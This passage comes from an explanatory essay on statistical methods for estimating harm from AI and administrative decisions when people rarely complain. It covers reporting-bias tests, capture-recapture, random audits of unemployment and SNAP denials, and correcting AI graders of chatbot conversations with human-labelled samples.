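One of their tests works like a series of bets. The overseer starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that a group's overrepresentation exceeds β. If β is 2, a group that makes up 10% of the population must send more than 20% of reports for the bet to pay off in the long run. At the largest stake the method allows, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 1 (0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8), and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $290 is at most 1 in 290. An overseer who tests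 29 groups at once and flags any group whose dollar reaches $290 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever flagging one wrongly.

That guarantee covers overrepresentation among the reports, not harm. The tests also take longer to flag a small group than a large one with the same overrepresentation.

### The vaccine and mortgage tests

Dai and colleagues replayed reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination in the order the US reporting system received them in 2021. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and estimated each group's share of vaccinations from official figures. With β set to 2, the betting test correctly flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May.

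The test did not require knowing in advance which group to look at, but someone had to suspect myocarditis first, because the researchers selected reports that mentioned it. Mistaken reports can also affect the result, since a flag at β = 2 shows that a group suffered real cases only if its unaffected members reported at no more than twice the average rate. The vaccine system supplements patients' reports with those that manufacturers and health professionals have a duty to make. A reporting system for AI that relied on volunteers would probably have larger gaps.

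The mortgage test is closer to the decisions that AI systems make. It used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. Because no reporting system existed, they simulated three patterns of reporting and ran each 100 times. The table gives average results for the betting test.

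| Who reports | Reports before first flag, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first flag, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Every refused applicant | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting test found groups with a clearly raised risk under all three patterns. With β at 1.8 instead of 1.2, the flagged groups were somewhat worse off on average, but the test needed 11 to 26 times as many reports.

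A faster test with only an approximate guarantee did worse in one setting. When β was 1.6 and reports came mostly from applicants with poor finances, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. Under that reporting pattern, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so the guaranteed minimum relative risk was only 0.6 (1.6 ÷ 2.7).

The simulations also leave out the problem that matters most for non-complainers, which is that some groups may report less often than others even after similar harm, as Raval's fraud cases suggest. In the simulations, an applicant's chance of reporting depended on finances, never directly on race, sex or age, so Black and white applicants with healthy finances were equally likely to report.

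### Why the test misses a group that rarely reports

In the earlier example of two equally large groups, reporting differs so widely that Group B files 12 complaints to Group A's 20, despite suffering three times as much harm.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 50% | 50% |
| Share of reports | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Overrepresentation | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Report-to-incidence ratio, relative to average | 2.5 | 0.5 |
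| True relative risk | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Given enough reports, a test at β = 1.2 will flag Group A, whose members suffer half the average rate of harm. It will almost never flag Group B, because Group B is underrepresented among the reports. More reports make both results more certain.

The bound still holds, but it would be a mistake to assume that b is close to 1. Group A's report-to-incidence ratio is 2.5 times the average, so a flag at 1.2 guarantees a relative risk of at least 0.48. The true relative risk is 0.5.

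No choice of b helps with Group B, because the method supports conclusions only about groups it flags. A group whose report-to-incidence ratio is half the average must suffer more than 2.4 times the average harm before a test at β = 1.2 can be expected to flag it. A group that never reports will stay unflagged however much harm it suffers. An overseer can therefore treat a flag as a reason for a system review, but can't take reassurance from the lack of one.

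Nobody could run the test on most AI systems yet. Dai and colleagues (2026) write that public systems for collecting and pooling individual reports about AI are not in mainstream use, and their example of a bank's loan algorithm is hypothetical. The test also requires data on the make-up of the reference population, which companies would have to disclose.

### Using repeat reports of the same event

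Liu and colleagues estimate the reporting rate from duplicate reports instead of assuming it. Their data on New York's street trees record when each report arrived, which reports concerned the same problem, and when the city inspected it. The first report establishes that a problem exists, and later ones show how readily people report that kind of problem.

Suppose 100 fallen branches in one district each stay in place for ten days after the first report, and residents send 50 further reports in that time. That is 50 reports in 1,000 branch-days, or one per branch every 20 days. If residents report at a steady rate, the first report of each branch also took an average of 20 days to arrive. In a second district, 100 further reports over the same number of branch-days would imply an average delay of ten days.

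The calculation leaves out the first report because the city sees only branches that someone has reported. Counting it would make residents look quicker to report than they are.

The same model also gives the share of problems that nobody reports. If a branch lies in the street for 30 days before a neighbour clears it, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−30/20), or 22%, in the first district and e^(−30/10), or 5%, in the second. An overseer could use these figures to scale up each district's count, but only if the data include duplicate reports. Liu and colleagues prove that without duplicates, it is impossible to separate how often problems occur from how readily people report them.

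Tropical Storm Isaias allowed the researchers to check their estimates of reporting delays. When it hit New York on 4 August 2020, the parks department received 15,266 requests in a day instead of the usual 200 or so. Since the storm had caused most of the damage at about the same time, the researchers knew roughly how long each report had taken. When they sorted incidents into 30 bins by predicted delay, the correlation between the bins' average predicted and actual delays was 0.88, but for individual incidents it was only 0.20. The method therefore seems reliable for comparing types of problem or neighbourhoods, but not for estimating how long a single tree went unreported. The check also covers only damage that somebody reported within ten days.

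The method assumes that people report independently of one another. It overestimates the reporting rate if one resident calls five times, and underestimates it if residents stay silent because they think a neighbour has already called. It also needs many duplicate reports, but the tree problems the city inspected drew an average of only 1.41 reports each.

Most harmful AI decisions are never reported more than once, because only the person affected is likely to report them. A hundred complaints from a hundred rejected applicants would look the same whether one harmed applicant in two complained or one in fifty.

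An overseer could instead treat the shared fault as the event and each complaint about it as a duplicate. Liu and colleagues suggest using software bug reports in a similar way. The duplicate complaints would indicate how quickly people report the fault, but not how many people it harmed. Reports about AI may also be far from independent. After ChatGPT's sycophantic update, one widely shared post could have prompted many others.

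### Comparing two overlapping lists

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many people are on neither. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and researchers now use it for people who are hard to count, such as drug users and victims of war.

Suppose an AI model wrongly stops 1,000 people's benefits. Of these, 200 appeal to the agency, 100 contact an advice charity, and 20 do both. The overseer sees only the two lists. A fifth of the charity's clients appealed, so if those clients are typical of everyone harmed, a fifth of everyone appealed. The 200 appeals then imply 1,000 harmed people:

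total = first list × second list ÷ number on both = 200 × 100 ÷ 20 = 1,000

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind this formula. The formula assumes that nobody joins or leaves the population between the lists and that everyone has the same nonzero chance of appearing on a given list. It also assumes that appearing on one list does not affect the chance of appearing on the other, and that the researcher matches people across the lists without error.

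Complaints are likely to break the second and third assumptions, because whatever helps someone appeal also helps them find a charity. In the next table, 200 of the harmed people are confident dealing with officials and the other 800 are not, while the lists are the same length as before.

| | Confident | Not confident | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Appeal to the agency | 120 | 80 | 200 |
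| Contact the charity | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Do both | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 800 | 500 |

The formula gives the correct total for each group separately but only half the true total when the groups are combined. The confident people appear on both lists, and this overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are. If the charity also helped its clients appeal, the overlap would grow and the estimate would fall further. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) gives a medical example in which people who test positive for hepatitis A tend to go on to hospital, so laboratory and hospital lists overlap too much.

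If people who win an appeal no longer need the charity, however, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

One remedy the table suggests is to make a separate estimate for each kind of person, but the overseer has to know who is confident, and files rarely record that. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes this approach and a second one, collecting more lists. With three or more lists, researchers can allow for links between pairs, but they must still assume that no further link involves all the lists at once.

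Dulce Rubio and colleagues used three lists to estimate deaths in the Gaza Strip from 7 October 2023 to 30 June 2024. Their estimate was 59,441 (95% confidence interval 50,708 to 68,173), about 26% above the official count. It was about 10% below earlier estimates, partly because they handled missing personal details differently.

Estimates of US police killings can depend heavily on the assumption of independence. The Bureau of Justice Statistics commissioned a study that matched the bureau's list of deaths during arrest with the FBI's list of justifiable homicides and applied capture-recapture. *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (Banks, Couzens and Planty, 2015) reports that the bureau's list contained 2,931 killings by police from 2003 to 2009, or about 420 a year.

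The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit, objected that the two lists were probably not independent. Its *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* explained that a killing on one list was more likely than average to be on the other, as HRDAG had usually found in its work on armed conflicts. Its statisticians Lum and Ball then allowed for this and estimated an average of 1,250 deaths a year, as Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) note in a correction to their own study. That is about three times the number on the bureau's list. But Lum and Ball had to use other projects to judge how strongly the lists were likely to be related. HRDAG (2015) therefore presents the work as an analysis of what would follow if American police records resembled those projects.

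More data on the two lists could not have settled the matter. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) points out that two models can fit the lists equally well and still give very different totals, because they differ only in what they assume about people on neither list. It recommends giving no estimate if no such assumption is defensible.

A less drastic option is to report a range. Sun, Van Baelen and Plettinckx (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, calculate one from limits on how strongly the lists could be linked. A simple version works for the benefits example, where 40% of the charity's 100 clients appealed. If the overseer believes that clients were between one and three times as likely to appeal as harmed people overall, then between 13.3% and 40% of all harmed people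 appealed, and the total number harmed was between 500 and 1,500, a range that includes the true figure of 1,000.

AI incident databases are a poor source for the two lists. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely on the press, so a widely reported case is likely to be in both, which pushes the estimate down. Missed matches push it up, and they are likely because the two databases group events differently and, as Mengesha and colleagues note, define incidents slightly differently. Missing half of the true matches would double the estimate. It is unclear which error would be larger.

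*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a more specialised list covering failures of AI agents, has similar problems. It warns that its counts reflect who publishes, with one research site supplying the most records, and do not estimate how often failures occur. Two lists from less closely related sources, such as an agency's appeals and a hospital's records, would be more promising.

### Learning from reported cases only

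The fourth method uses records of everyone, including people who never reported, but has outcomes only for those who did. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson developed it in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* because emergency department doctors correctly diagnose only about a quarter of intimate partner violence cases, and that share varies between racial groups. A diagnosis corresponds to a successful complaint, and an undiagnosed patient may or may not be a victim.

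The method is to find features that make a diagnosis more likely within each group, then compare how common those features are across groups. The invented figures below illustrate this for an AI system that denies benefits to 1,000 people in each of two groups. Some of these people's files contain mismatched income records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials with mismatched records | 200 | 600 |
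| Successful appeals among them | 40 (20%) | 24 (4%) |
| Denials with consistent records | 800 | 400 |
| Successful appeals among them | 40 (5%) | 4 (1%) |
| All successful appeals | 80 | 28 |

Group B appears to have about a third as many wrong denials as Group A if we count only successful appeals. But in both groups, a file with mismatched records is four times as likely as a consistent file to lead to a successful appeal. The method therefore treats a mismatched file as four times as likely to contain a wrong denial, and attributes Group B's lower percentages to less frequent appeals. It gives each mismatched file a weight of 4 and each consistent file a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.6 in Group A and 2.8 in Group B, so wrong denials are an estimated 1.75 times as common in Group B (2.8 ÷ 1.6).

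The method cannot establish how many denials were wrong. The figures fit a system that wrongly denies 40% of mismatched files and 10% of consistent ones, if half of those harmed in Group A and a tenth of those harmed in Group B appeal successfully. They fit equally well if the system makes twice as many errors and people appeal half as often, and the ratio between the groups is 1.75 in both cases.

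Shanmugam and colleagues assume that every recorded case is genuine, that every harmed person within a group is equally likely to be recorded, and that people with the same features are equally likely to have suffered the harm, whichever group they belong to.

The second assumption would fail if mismatched records made a wrong denial easier to prove. People with mismatched records would then win more appeals even if their denials were no more likely to be wrong, and the weight of 4 would be too high.

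The third assumption is a bigger problem when measuring discrimination by AI. Suppose both groups have the same mix of files, but the system wrongly denies Group B twice as often for identical files. The method will treat the difference in appeals as a difference in reporting and estimate that both groups suffer equal harm. Shanmugam and colleagues prove that the estimate is still a lower limit on the disparity if the group with more harm overall also has a risk that is higher by a constant factor for identical files. If the group with less harm overall has the higher risk for identical files, the estimate exaggerates the disparity.

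Users can check the method's assumptions in two ways. If a more flexible model predicts the recorded cases better, or if the method's predictions are accurate for one group but not another, at least one assumption is wrong. Passing both checks does not prove the assumptions, because nobody knows the truth about the unrecorded cases.

The researchers also tested the method on real hospital records with simulated illnesses added, so they knew the true ratio. Its estimates stayed close to that ratio, while some earlier methods gave more than four times the true figure. The researchers then applied the method to adult women's visits in two datasets, one from a Boston hospital and the other a national sample of 33.1 million emergency visits by patients of all kinds. They estimated that partner violence was 2.4 to 2.7 times as common among patients on Medicaid as among other patients.

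In the corrected national data, it was 16% more common among women from the poorest quarter of areas than among everyone else, and 13% less common among women from the richest quarter. Uncorrected diagnoses showed no consistent trend with income, which suggests that doctors miss more cases among poorer women. The corrected figures agree with earlier research, but they can't be checked against the true number of cases because no such count exists.

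In *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) tested an earlier version of the method on about 448,000 online comments. Several people had rated each comment, and it was labeled toxic only if a majority rated it so. Among the comments not labeled toxic, those the method ranked as most likely to be toxic had been rated toxic by more people. Besides comparing groups, the method can therefore suggest which unreported cases to review first.

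### People with no chance of appearing

Suppose the AI model in the capture-recapture example also wrongly stopped the benefits of 500 people who would never appeal or approach a charity, perhaps because they assume their entitlement has ended. They would appear on neither list, so even an overseer who correctly sorted everyone else into confident and unconfident people would still estimate that 1,000 people were harmed, when the true number is 1,500. A wider range could include the missing 500, but only if the overseer had guessed that they might exist.

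The first two methods would also miss harm to people who never report it. If these people all belonged to one group, they would lower its report-to-incidence ratio by adding harm but no reports, so a test of overrepresentation would be no more likely to flag the group. The method that uses duplicate reports would miss these harms because it needs a first report to start from.

Only the fourth method can estimate harm to people who never report, and only if there are records of them. If nobody in Group B had appealed, Group A's appeals would still show that mismatched files were four times as likely to contain a wrong denial. Applying those weights to Group B's files would again give a ratio of 1.75. But without appeals from Group B, the complaint data could not be used to test whether the system treats identical files from the two groups alike. A reviewer would have to examine a random sample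 of Group B's files to find out.

None of the four methods covers people without a record, such as a woman who does not know that someone has made a fabricated sexual image of her, or a person who gave up on a benefits claim before the system logged it. Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their results, which cover women who went to an emergency department but cannot measure violence against women who never seek medical care.

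## Reviewing random samples of cases, contested or not

An overseer who audits cases at random doesn't have to guess how readily people complain. The overseer lists every case the system decided, re-examines a random sample and extrapolates the results to the whole list. Someone who never thought of appealing is as likely to be selected as someone who appealed at once.

Federal inspectors reviewed a random sample of health insurance denials from one week in 2019, whether or not anyone had contested them. Two US benefit programmes, unemployment insurance and food assistance, review random samples of their cases all year round. Those two programmes' audits began long before agencies used modern AI, so any lessons for AI have to be inferred, but the sampling arithmetic is the same whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

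### From a sample to everyone

Suppose an agency's AI model denies 100,000 claims. People appeal 10,000 of the denials and win 8,000 of the appeals. If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the appeals show only that between 8,000 and 98,000 denials were wrong.

The agency now draws 500 of the 90,000 unappealed denials at random, and reviewers find that 40 were wrong. That is 8% of the sample, which implies about 7,200 wrong denials among the 90,000. A different 500 files would have given a slightly different answer, and the usual formula for the 95% range is:

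p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is 8% and n is 500, so the range is 8% plus or minus 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 5,100 to 9,300 denials. Adding the 8,000 successful appeals gives a total between 13,100 and 17,300. Reading one file in 180 narrows the width of the range of possible totals from 90,000 to about 4,200.

The precision depends on the number of files reviewed and hardly at all on the length of the list. A sample of 500 from nine million denials would also have a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many reviews.

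The formula works only if the reviewers see a random sample of files. The 500 most recent files, or 500 from offices that volunteer, could be unrepresentative, just as complaints are.

### Unemployment insurance

State agencies decide claims for unemployment benefits in the United States, under federal oversight. The Department of Labor began random audits of benefit payments in 1987, particularly to find overpayments. Woodbury and Vroman's *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits* (2001) reports on a pilot audit of denials in five states in 1997–98, when nobody knew how many eligible people the states were turning away. Wrongful denials might cost workers more than 3% of all regular state benefits paid, according to the pilot estimate cited in O'Rourke's *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from the National Employment Law Project. National sampling of denials began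 in August 2001.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* sets out the design. Every week each state draws random samples from three lists of denials:

- Monetary denials, where the worker earned too little or worked too few hours to qualify.
- Separation denials, which turn on how the job ended, for example because the worker quit without good cause.
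- Nonseparation denials, for other reasons, such as not looking for work or not reporting as required.

The normal sample is three denials of each kind a week, or about 150 of each a year. Investigators start from the case file, but they also seek new information from the worker, employers and third parties. They examine only the state's reason for denying the claim. If the state said a woman had quit without good cause, they look into why she left and do not check her earnings.

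O'Rourke gives the national results for the 2023 reporting year. The last column multiplies the rate by the number of denials.

| Type of denial | All denials | Denials reviewed | Improper | Implied improper denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 1,430,307 | 7,469 | 11.26% | 161,000 |
| Separation | 1,406,929 | 7,719 | 11.05% | 155,000 |
| Nonseparation | 3,296,361 | 7,726 | 12.94% | 427,000 |

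States therefore issued about 743,000 improper denials, or 12% of the total. The number of people affected is smaller, because one person can receive several denials. In 2020 the rate for monetary denials was higher, at 17.68%. There are no national rates for 2021, when the department relaxed its sampling rules because of the pandemic and only seven states sampled denials.

Reinvestigating a case finds errors that rereading its file would miss. In about 45% of improper monetary denials, the agency had followed its procedures and could not have detected the error by doing so. For instance, if an employer wrongly treats a worker as an independent contractor, her wages never reach the state's records, and a reviewer who checked only those records would agree that she had earned too little to qualify. By contrast, in half of improper separation denials, the agency had identified the issue but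 taken the wrong action.

The results also suggest how much appeals can overstate the error rate. O'Rourke cites a 2022 report by California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which found that appeals there reversed half of the decisions people contested. In the state's random samples for 2023, 26% of monetary denials, 23% of separation denials and 36% of nonseparation denials were improper. The years differ, but the pattern matches health insurance, where a contested denial was more likely to be wrong than an uncontested one.

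### What happens to the wrong denials that an audit finds

The 2023 audits covered 22,914 denials, about one in 270. Investigators can help the people in those cases directly, but this helps others who were wrongly denied only if the agency finds the cause of the errors and corrects it in their cases too.

Even workers whose sampled denials are found improper don't always get paid. Nationally, about two-thirds of the improper monetary denials led to a payment, compared with 42% of the improper separation denials and 48% of the improper nonseparation denials. Some workers went unpaid because they were ineligible on another ground, and others because state rules made the decision final. In Georgia, state rules made roughly three-quarters of the improper monetary denials final.

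Others lost the money because they had stopped claiming. Workers must file a claim for each week of unemployment, and O'Rourke notes that some don't realise they have to keep filing after a denial in case it is later reversed. A person who takes the refusal as final may therefore get nothing for the later weeks, even if her case is randomly selected for review and an investigator finds that the refusal was wrong.

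The audit could also help show who doesn't appeal. The department's data collection form for denials has fields for the worker's sex, race, education and date of birth, whether the worker appealed, and how the appeal ended. With enough cases, researchers could compare the people who appealed wrong denials with those who did not. They can't make that comparison with the totals that Medicare Advantage insurers report.

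### How far 150 cases go

Each national rate is based on more than 7,000 cases, but a state has only about 150 cases of each type. The U.S. Department of Labor's template for state reports, *Benefit Accuracy Measurement BAM Denied Claims Accuracy Sample Error Rates* (2025), uses an invented state with 128 completed monetary cases and an improper denial rate of 11.55%. The margin of error is 5.95 percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5.6% to 17.5%.

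Dividing a state's sample into smaller categories soon leaves few cases in each. California's rate of improper denials over work searches was 30.15%, but that rate came from only eight sampled cases. A rate based on so few cases can suggest where to look next, but it shouldn't be used to rank states.

A small sample is enough to expose a very bad system. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, MiDAS, falsely accused thousands of workers, and O'Rourke reports that it had an error rate of 93% in its first two years. At that rate, ten accusations picked at random would have included about nine false ones on average. An overseer could have seen that something was wrong by having someone reinvestigate ten cases, without precise statistics.

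### Food assistance and the meaning of an error

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps tens of millions of Americans buy food. States review a random sample of cases every month, including households whose benefits they denied, terminated or suspended. For fiscal 2023, the federal government reported a "case and procedural error rate" of 44.5% for these denials, terminations and suspensions.

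USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains that a case counts as an error if the decision was wrong, the notice was defective or late, or the state departed from the required procedure. The decision itself was wrong in 17% of these households' cases, so reading the headline figure of nearly half as a rate of wrongful denial would overstate the problem by a factor of about 2.6.

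The other errors still matter, particularly to people who might have appealed. States sent no notice in 7% of cases, and in 15% the notice was not specific, clear or understandable. A household that gets no letter, or one it can't understand, may not learn that it has anything to contest. Notice errors are one reason people don't complain, so an overseer should keep counting them, but separately from the share of wrong decisions.

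The combined rate has since fallen. It was 43.81% in fiscal 2024, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), and 38.34% in fiscal 2025. The 2025 figure appears in the North Carolina health department's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026), along with states' own results for October 2025 to February 2026, which average 36.37%. These totals don't show whether states are making fewer wrong decisions or writing better letters.

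Some of the changes within states are too abrupt to suggest a gradual improvement in judgment. Compared with the same five months a year earlier, Oklahoma's rate fell from 68% to 18%, while Ohio's rose from 33% to 69%. A faulty standard letter or procedure may explain such changes, since it can put an error into almost every case until the state corrects it. Something similar happened in California, where investigators found errors in 97% of monetary denials of unemployment claims, but only 26% of the denials were improper. Most of the errors were in the procedure for checking an alternative period of earnings, and that check would usually not have changed the result.

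Anyone auditing an AI system must also decide what counts as an error. A model could reach the right decision but give a false reason, or reach the wrong decision and explain it clearly. If reviewers record only "error" or "no error", the developer could halve the error rate by improving the explanations without correcting any wrong denials.

### Rare harms need many more reviews

Benefit denials are wrong often enough that reviewers can learn a lot from a few hundred cases. Many of the harms people worry about with chatbots are far rarer, and a reviewer may find none in a sample of that size.

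Reviewers who find no harm in a random sample can still set an upper limit on the harm rate. If the rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no harm is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of finding none is approximately 3 ÷ n. If reviewers had found no wrong denials in their 500 files, the upper limit would have been about 0.6%, or 540 of the 90,000 people. The same formula gives the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one case of harm.

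| Harm rate | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Finding one case of a harm proves that it happens but gives only a vague idea of how often. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value, reviewers need to find about 96 cases of the harm. If it occurs in 1 of every 1,000 files, they have to read about 96,000 files. At ten minutes per file, that would take eight people about a year.

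An overseer who can't do this should report the upper limit on the rate of harm instead of saying the audit found no problem. Finding no cases in a sample of 500 is compatible with a harm that affects one person in 200, or 5,000 people in a system with a million users.

### Making small groups measurable

A simple random sample reflects the make-up of the list, so it contains few people from a small group. Suppose 80,000 of the 90,000 unappealed denials went to Group A and 10,000 went to Group B, whose members rarely appeal. A simple random sample of 500 would include about 56 people from Group B.

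In a stratified sample, the overseer instead draws separately from each group. The figures here are again invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unappealed denials | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Found wrong | 15 (6%) | 60 (24%) |
| Denials that each reviewed case represents | 320 | 40 |
| Estimated wrong denials | 4,800 | 2,400 |

The overseer can now see that Group B's denials are wrong four times as often. The margin of error for Group B's 24% error rate is about 5 points, compared with 11 points if the sample had included only 56 of its members.

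The results need to be weighted before they are added up, because Group B supplies half of the sample but only a ninth of the list. Each case counts for the number of denials it represents, which is 320 in Group A and 40 in Group B. The 15 errors in Group A therefore stand for 4,800 denials, and the 60 in Group B for 2,400. The total is again 7,200, or 8%. Without weights, the 75 errors that reviewers found in 500 files would wrongly suggest an error rate of 15%.

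This design assigns fewer reviews to the large group, so the margin of error for the overall total rises from about 2,100 denials to 2,400. This loss of precision matters little if the main purpose is to find out whether the system treats Group B worse.

The unemployment audits already work this way, with states as the groups. In 2023 investigators reviewed 134 monetary denials in California and 146 in Georgia, although California had issued 11 times as many as Georgia. Each Californian case represented about 1,170 denials and each Georgian case about 100. Pooling the two samples without weights would put the share of improper denials at about 30%. Weighting each case by the number of denials it represents gives 26%, which is close to California's own rate.

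Reviewers need to know each person's group before they draw the sample. Agencies may not hold data on ethnicity or disability, but they usually know a person's district, preferred language and whether someone else filled in the form. Any of these could define the groups if it is related to how readily people appeal. The groups do not have to match the people of interest exactly, because correct weights keep the overall estimate unbiased.

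### Sampling AI conversations

A chatbot company has a log of its users' conversations, which an outside overseer lacks. In October 2025 OpenAI used its logs to estimate how many ChatGPT users were in distress, whether or not they had reported a problem. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

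OpenAI was reporting about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. OpenAI could not have obtained these estimates from complaints. By comparison, New York Times reporters, who found cases by other routes, traced nearly 50 mental health crises a month later.

The estimates describe users' condition, not ChatGPT's effect on it. ChatGPT may reply sensibly to someone with signs of mania, and a user who was well when a conversation began may be unwell by the end. To estimate harm, reviewers would also have to judge the replies, ideally across whole conversations, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long ones.

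The answer also depends on whether one counts messages or users, and over what period. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users in a given week, perhaps because most of a distressed person's messages look ordinary. The share of users showing signs over a year could range from about 0.07%, if they were the same people every week, to 3.6%, if they were different people each week.

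OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement could change the numbers a great deal. The same is true of Sharma and colleagues' estimate that 0.076% of Claude conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Their grading model's ratings were usually close to a human's, but this does not show how often it rated a harmless conversation as severe. If it did so for 0.05% of harmless conversations, about two-thirds of the conversations behind the estimate would be false alarms.

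### Why an AI grader needs correcting

Companies use AI to grade conversations because people could never read enough of them. A model can grade a million in a short time, which seems to solve the problem of rare harms but creates another problem.

Suppose a company runs an AI grader on a million conversations, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The grader catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

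| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

There are about 11 false flags for every true one. A company that published the share of flagged conversations as its harm rate would report 1.09%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

The company could correct its estimate for the grader's errors, but only if it knew the error rates very precisely. If it assumed that the grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations when the real figure was 1.05%, its corrected estimate would be more than 50% too high. If the real figure was 0.9%, the estimate would fall below zero.

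A more reliable approach is to have people label a random sample of the same conversations. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues worked out how to combine the two sources in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023). For a harm rate, the basic version is:

corrected rate = grader's rate in all conversations + (humans' rate − grader's rate) in the labelled sample

Suppose the grader flags a common harm, misleading flattery, in 22% of a million conversations. People label a random sample of 1,000 of them and find flattery in 21%, while the grader flags 23.5% of the same sample. The grader therefore overstates the rate by 2.5 points, and subtracting this from 22% gives a corrected estimate of 19.5%. The estimate is lower than the 21% that people found because the grader flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full million.

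If the grader and the humans usually agree on individual conversations, adding the grader's labels can shrink the margin of error a lot. With plausible error rates in this example, the margin falls from about 2.5 points with human labels alone to 1.6, which is as good as labelling 2,500 conversations by hand. The method does not assume that the grader is accurate, so a bad grader leads to a wide margin rather than a wrong answer, as long as the labelled sample is random and the human labels are right.

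### Using a grader to find rare harms

The basic formula works badly for the harm that occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations. If people label 10,000 random conversations, they can expect to find about 10 harmful ones, but the grader will have wrongly flagged about 100 others. The number of false flags varies randomly, and that variation is large compared with the number of real cases. The corrected estimate therefore has a margin of about 0.2 percentage points, twice the harm rate, which is worse than the margin of about 0.06 from the 10,000 human labels alone.

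Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic's *PPI++* (2023) adjusts the formula so that a less useful grader has less influence. This prevents the damage, but at these error rates the grader would contribute very little.

The company can make better use of the grader through stratified sampling. It can sort conversations by the grader's verdict, then have people read a much larger share of the flagged conversations than of the rest. For example, they might read 2,000 of the 10,890 flagged conversations and 8,000 of the 989,110 others.

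In the flagged group, people should find about 165 harmful conversations, which gives an estimate of about 900 with a margin of 130. In the other group, they will probably find one or none. If they find none, the grader could have missed up to about 370 harmful conversations, by the 3 ÷ n rule. The total therefore lies between roughly 770 and 1,400. Reading 10,000 conversations without using the grader would give a range of about 500 to 1,800.

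Most of the remaining uncertainty is about harm that the grader does not flag. A company might try to save money by reading only flagged conversations, since nearly all the discoveries are there. Like a regulator that reads only complaints, it would then understand the flagged cases well but have no idea how many harmful cases the grader had missed.

A grader may also miss harm more often for some groups of users than for others. If it catches 90% of harmful conversations in English but 45% in Swahili, then relative to English speakers, Swahili speakers will appear to suffer half as much harm as they really do. A human-labelled sample reveals this only if it includes enough unflagged Swahili conversations, which is a reason to stratify by language as well.

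### When the reviewers are wrong

All these estimates treat the human reviewer's judgment as correct. Suppose 8% of denials are wrong, but reviewers miss a quarter of them. The audit's estimate will be about 6%, and a larger sample will only narrow the margin of error around that wrong figure. If reviewers instead catch every wrong denial but also mark 2% of the correct ones as wrong, the estimate will be nearly 10%.

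Reviewers may lack the facts they need to judge a case. The U.S. Department of Labor reports that in the 2024 unemployment audits, investigators completed reviews of 98% of the denials they sampled, but had no interview with the worker in 56% of monetary cases, 50% of separation cases and 41% of nonseparation cases. They had no interview in 19% of payment cases. Investigators can turn to employers and other sources, but a worker accused of misconduct may be the only person who would dispute the employer's account. If the workers who don't respond are also those who don't appeal, the audit probably understates wrong denials among the people it is supposed to reach.

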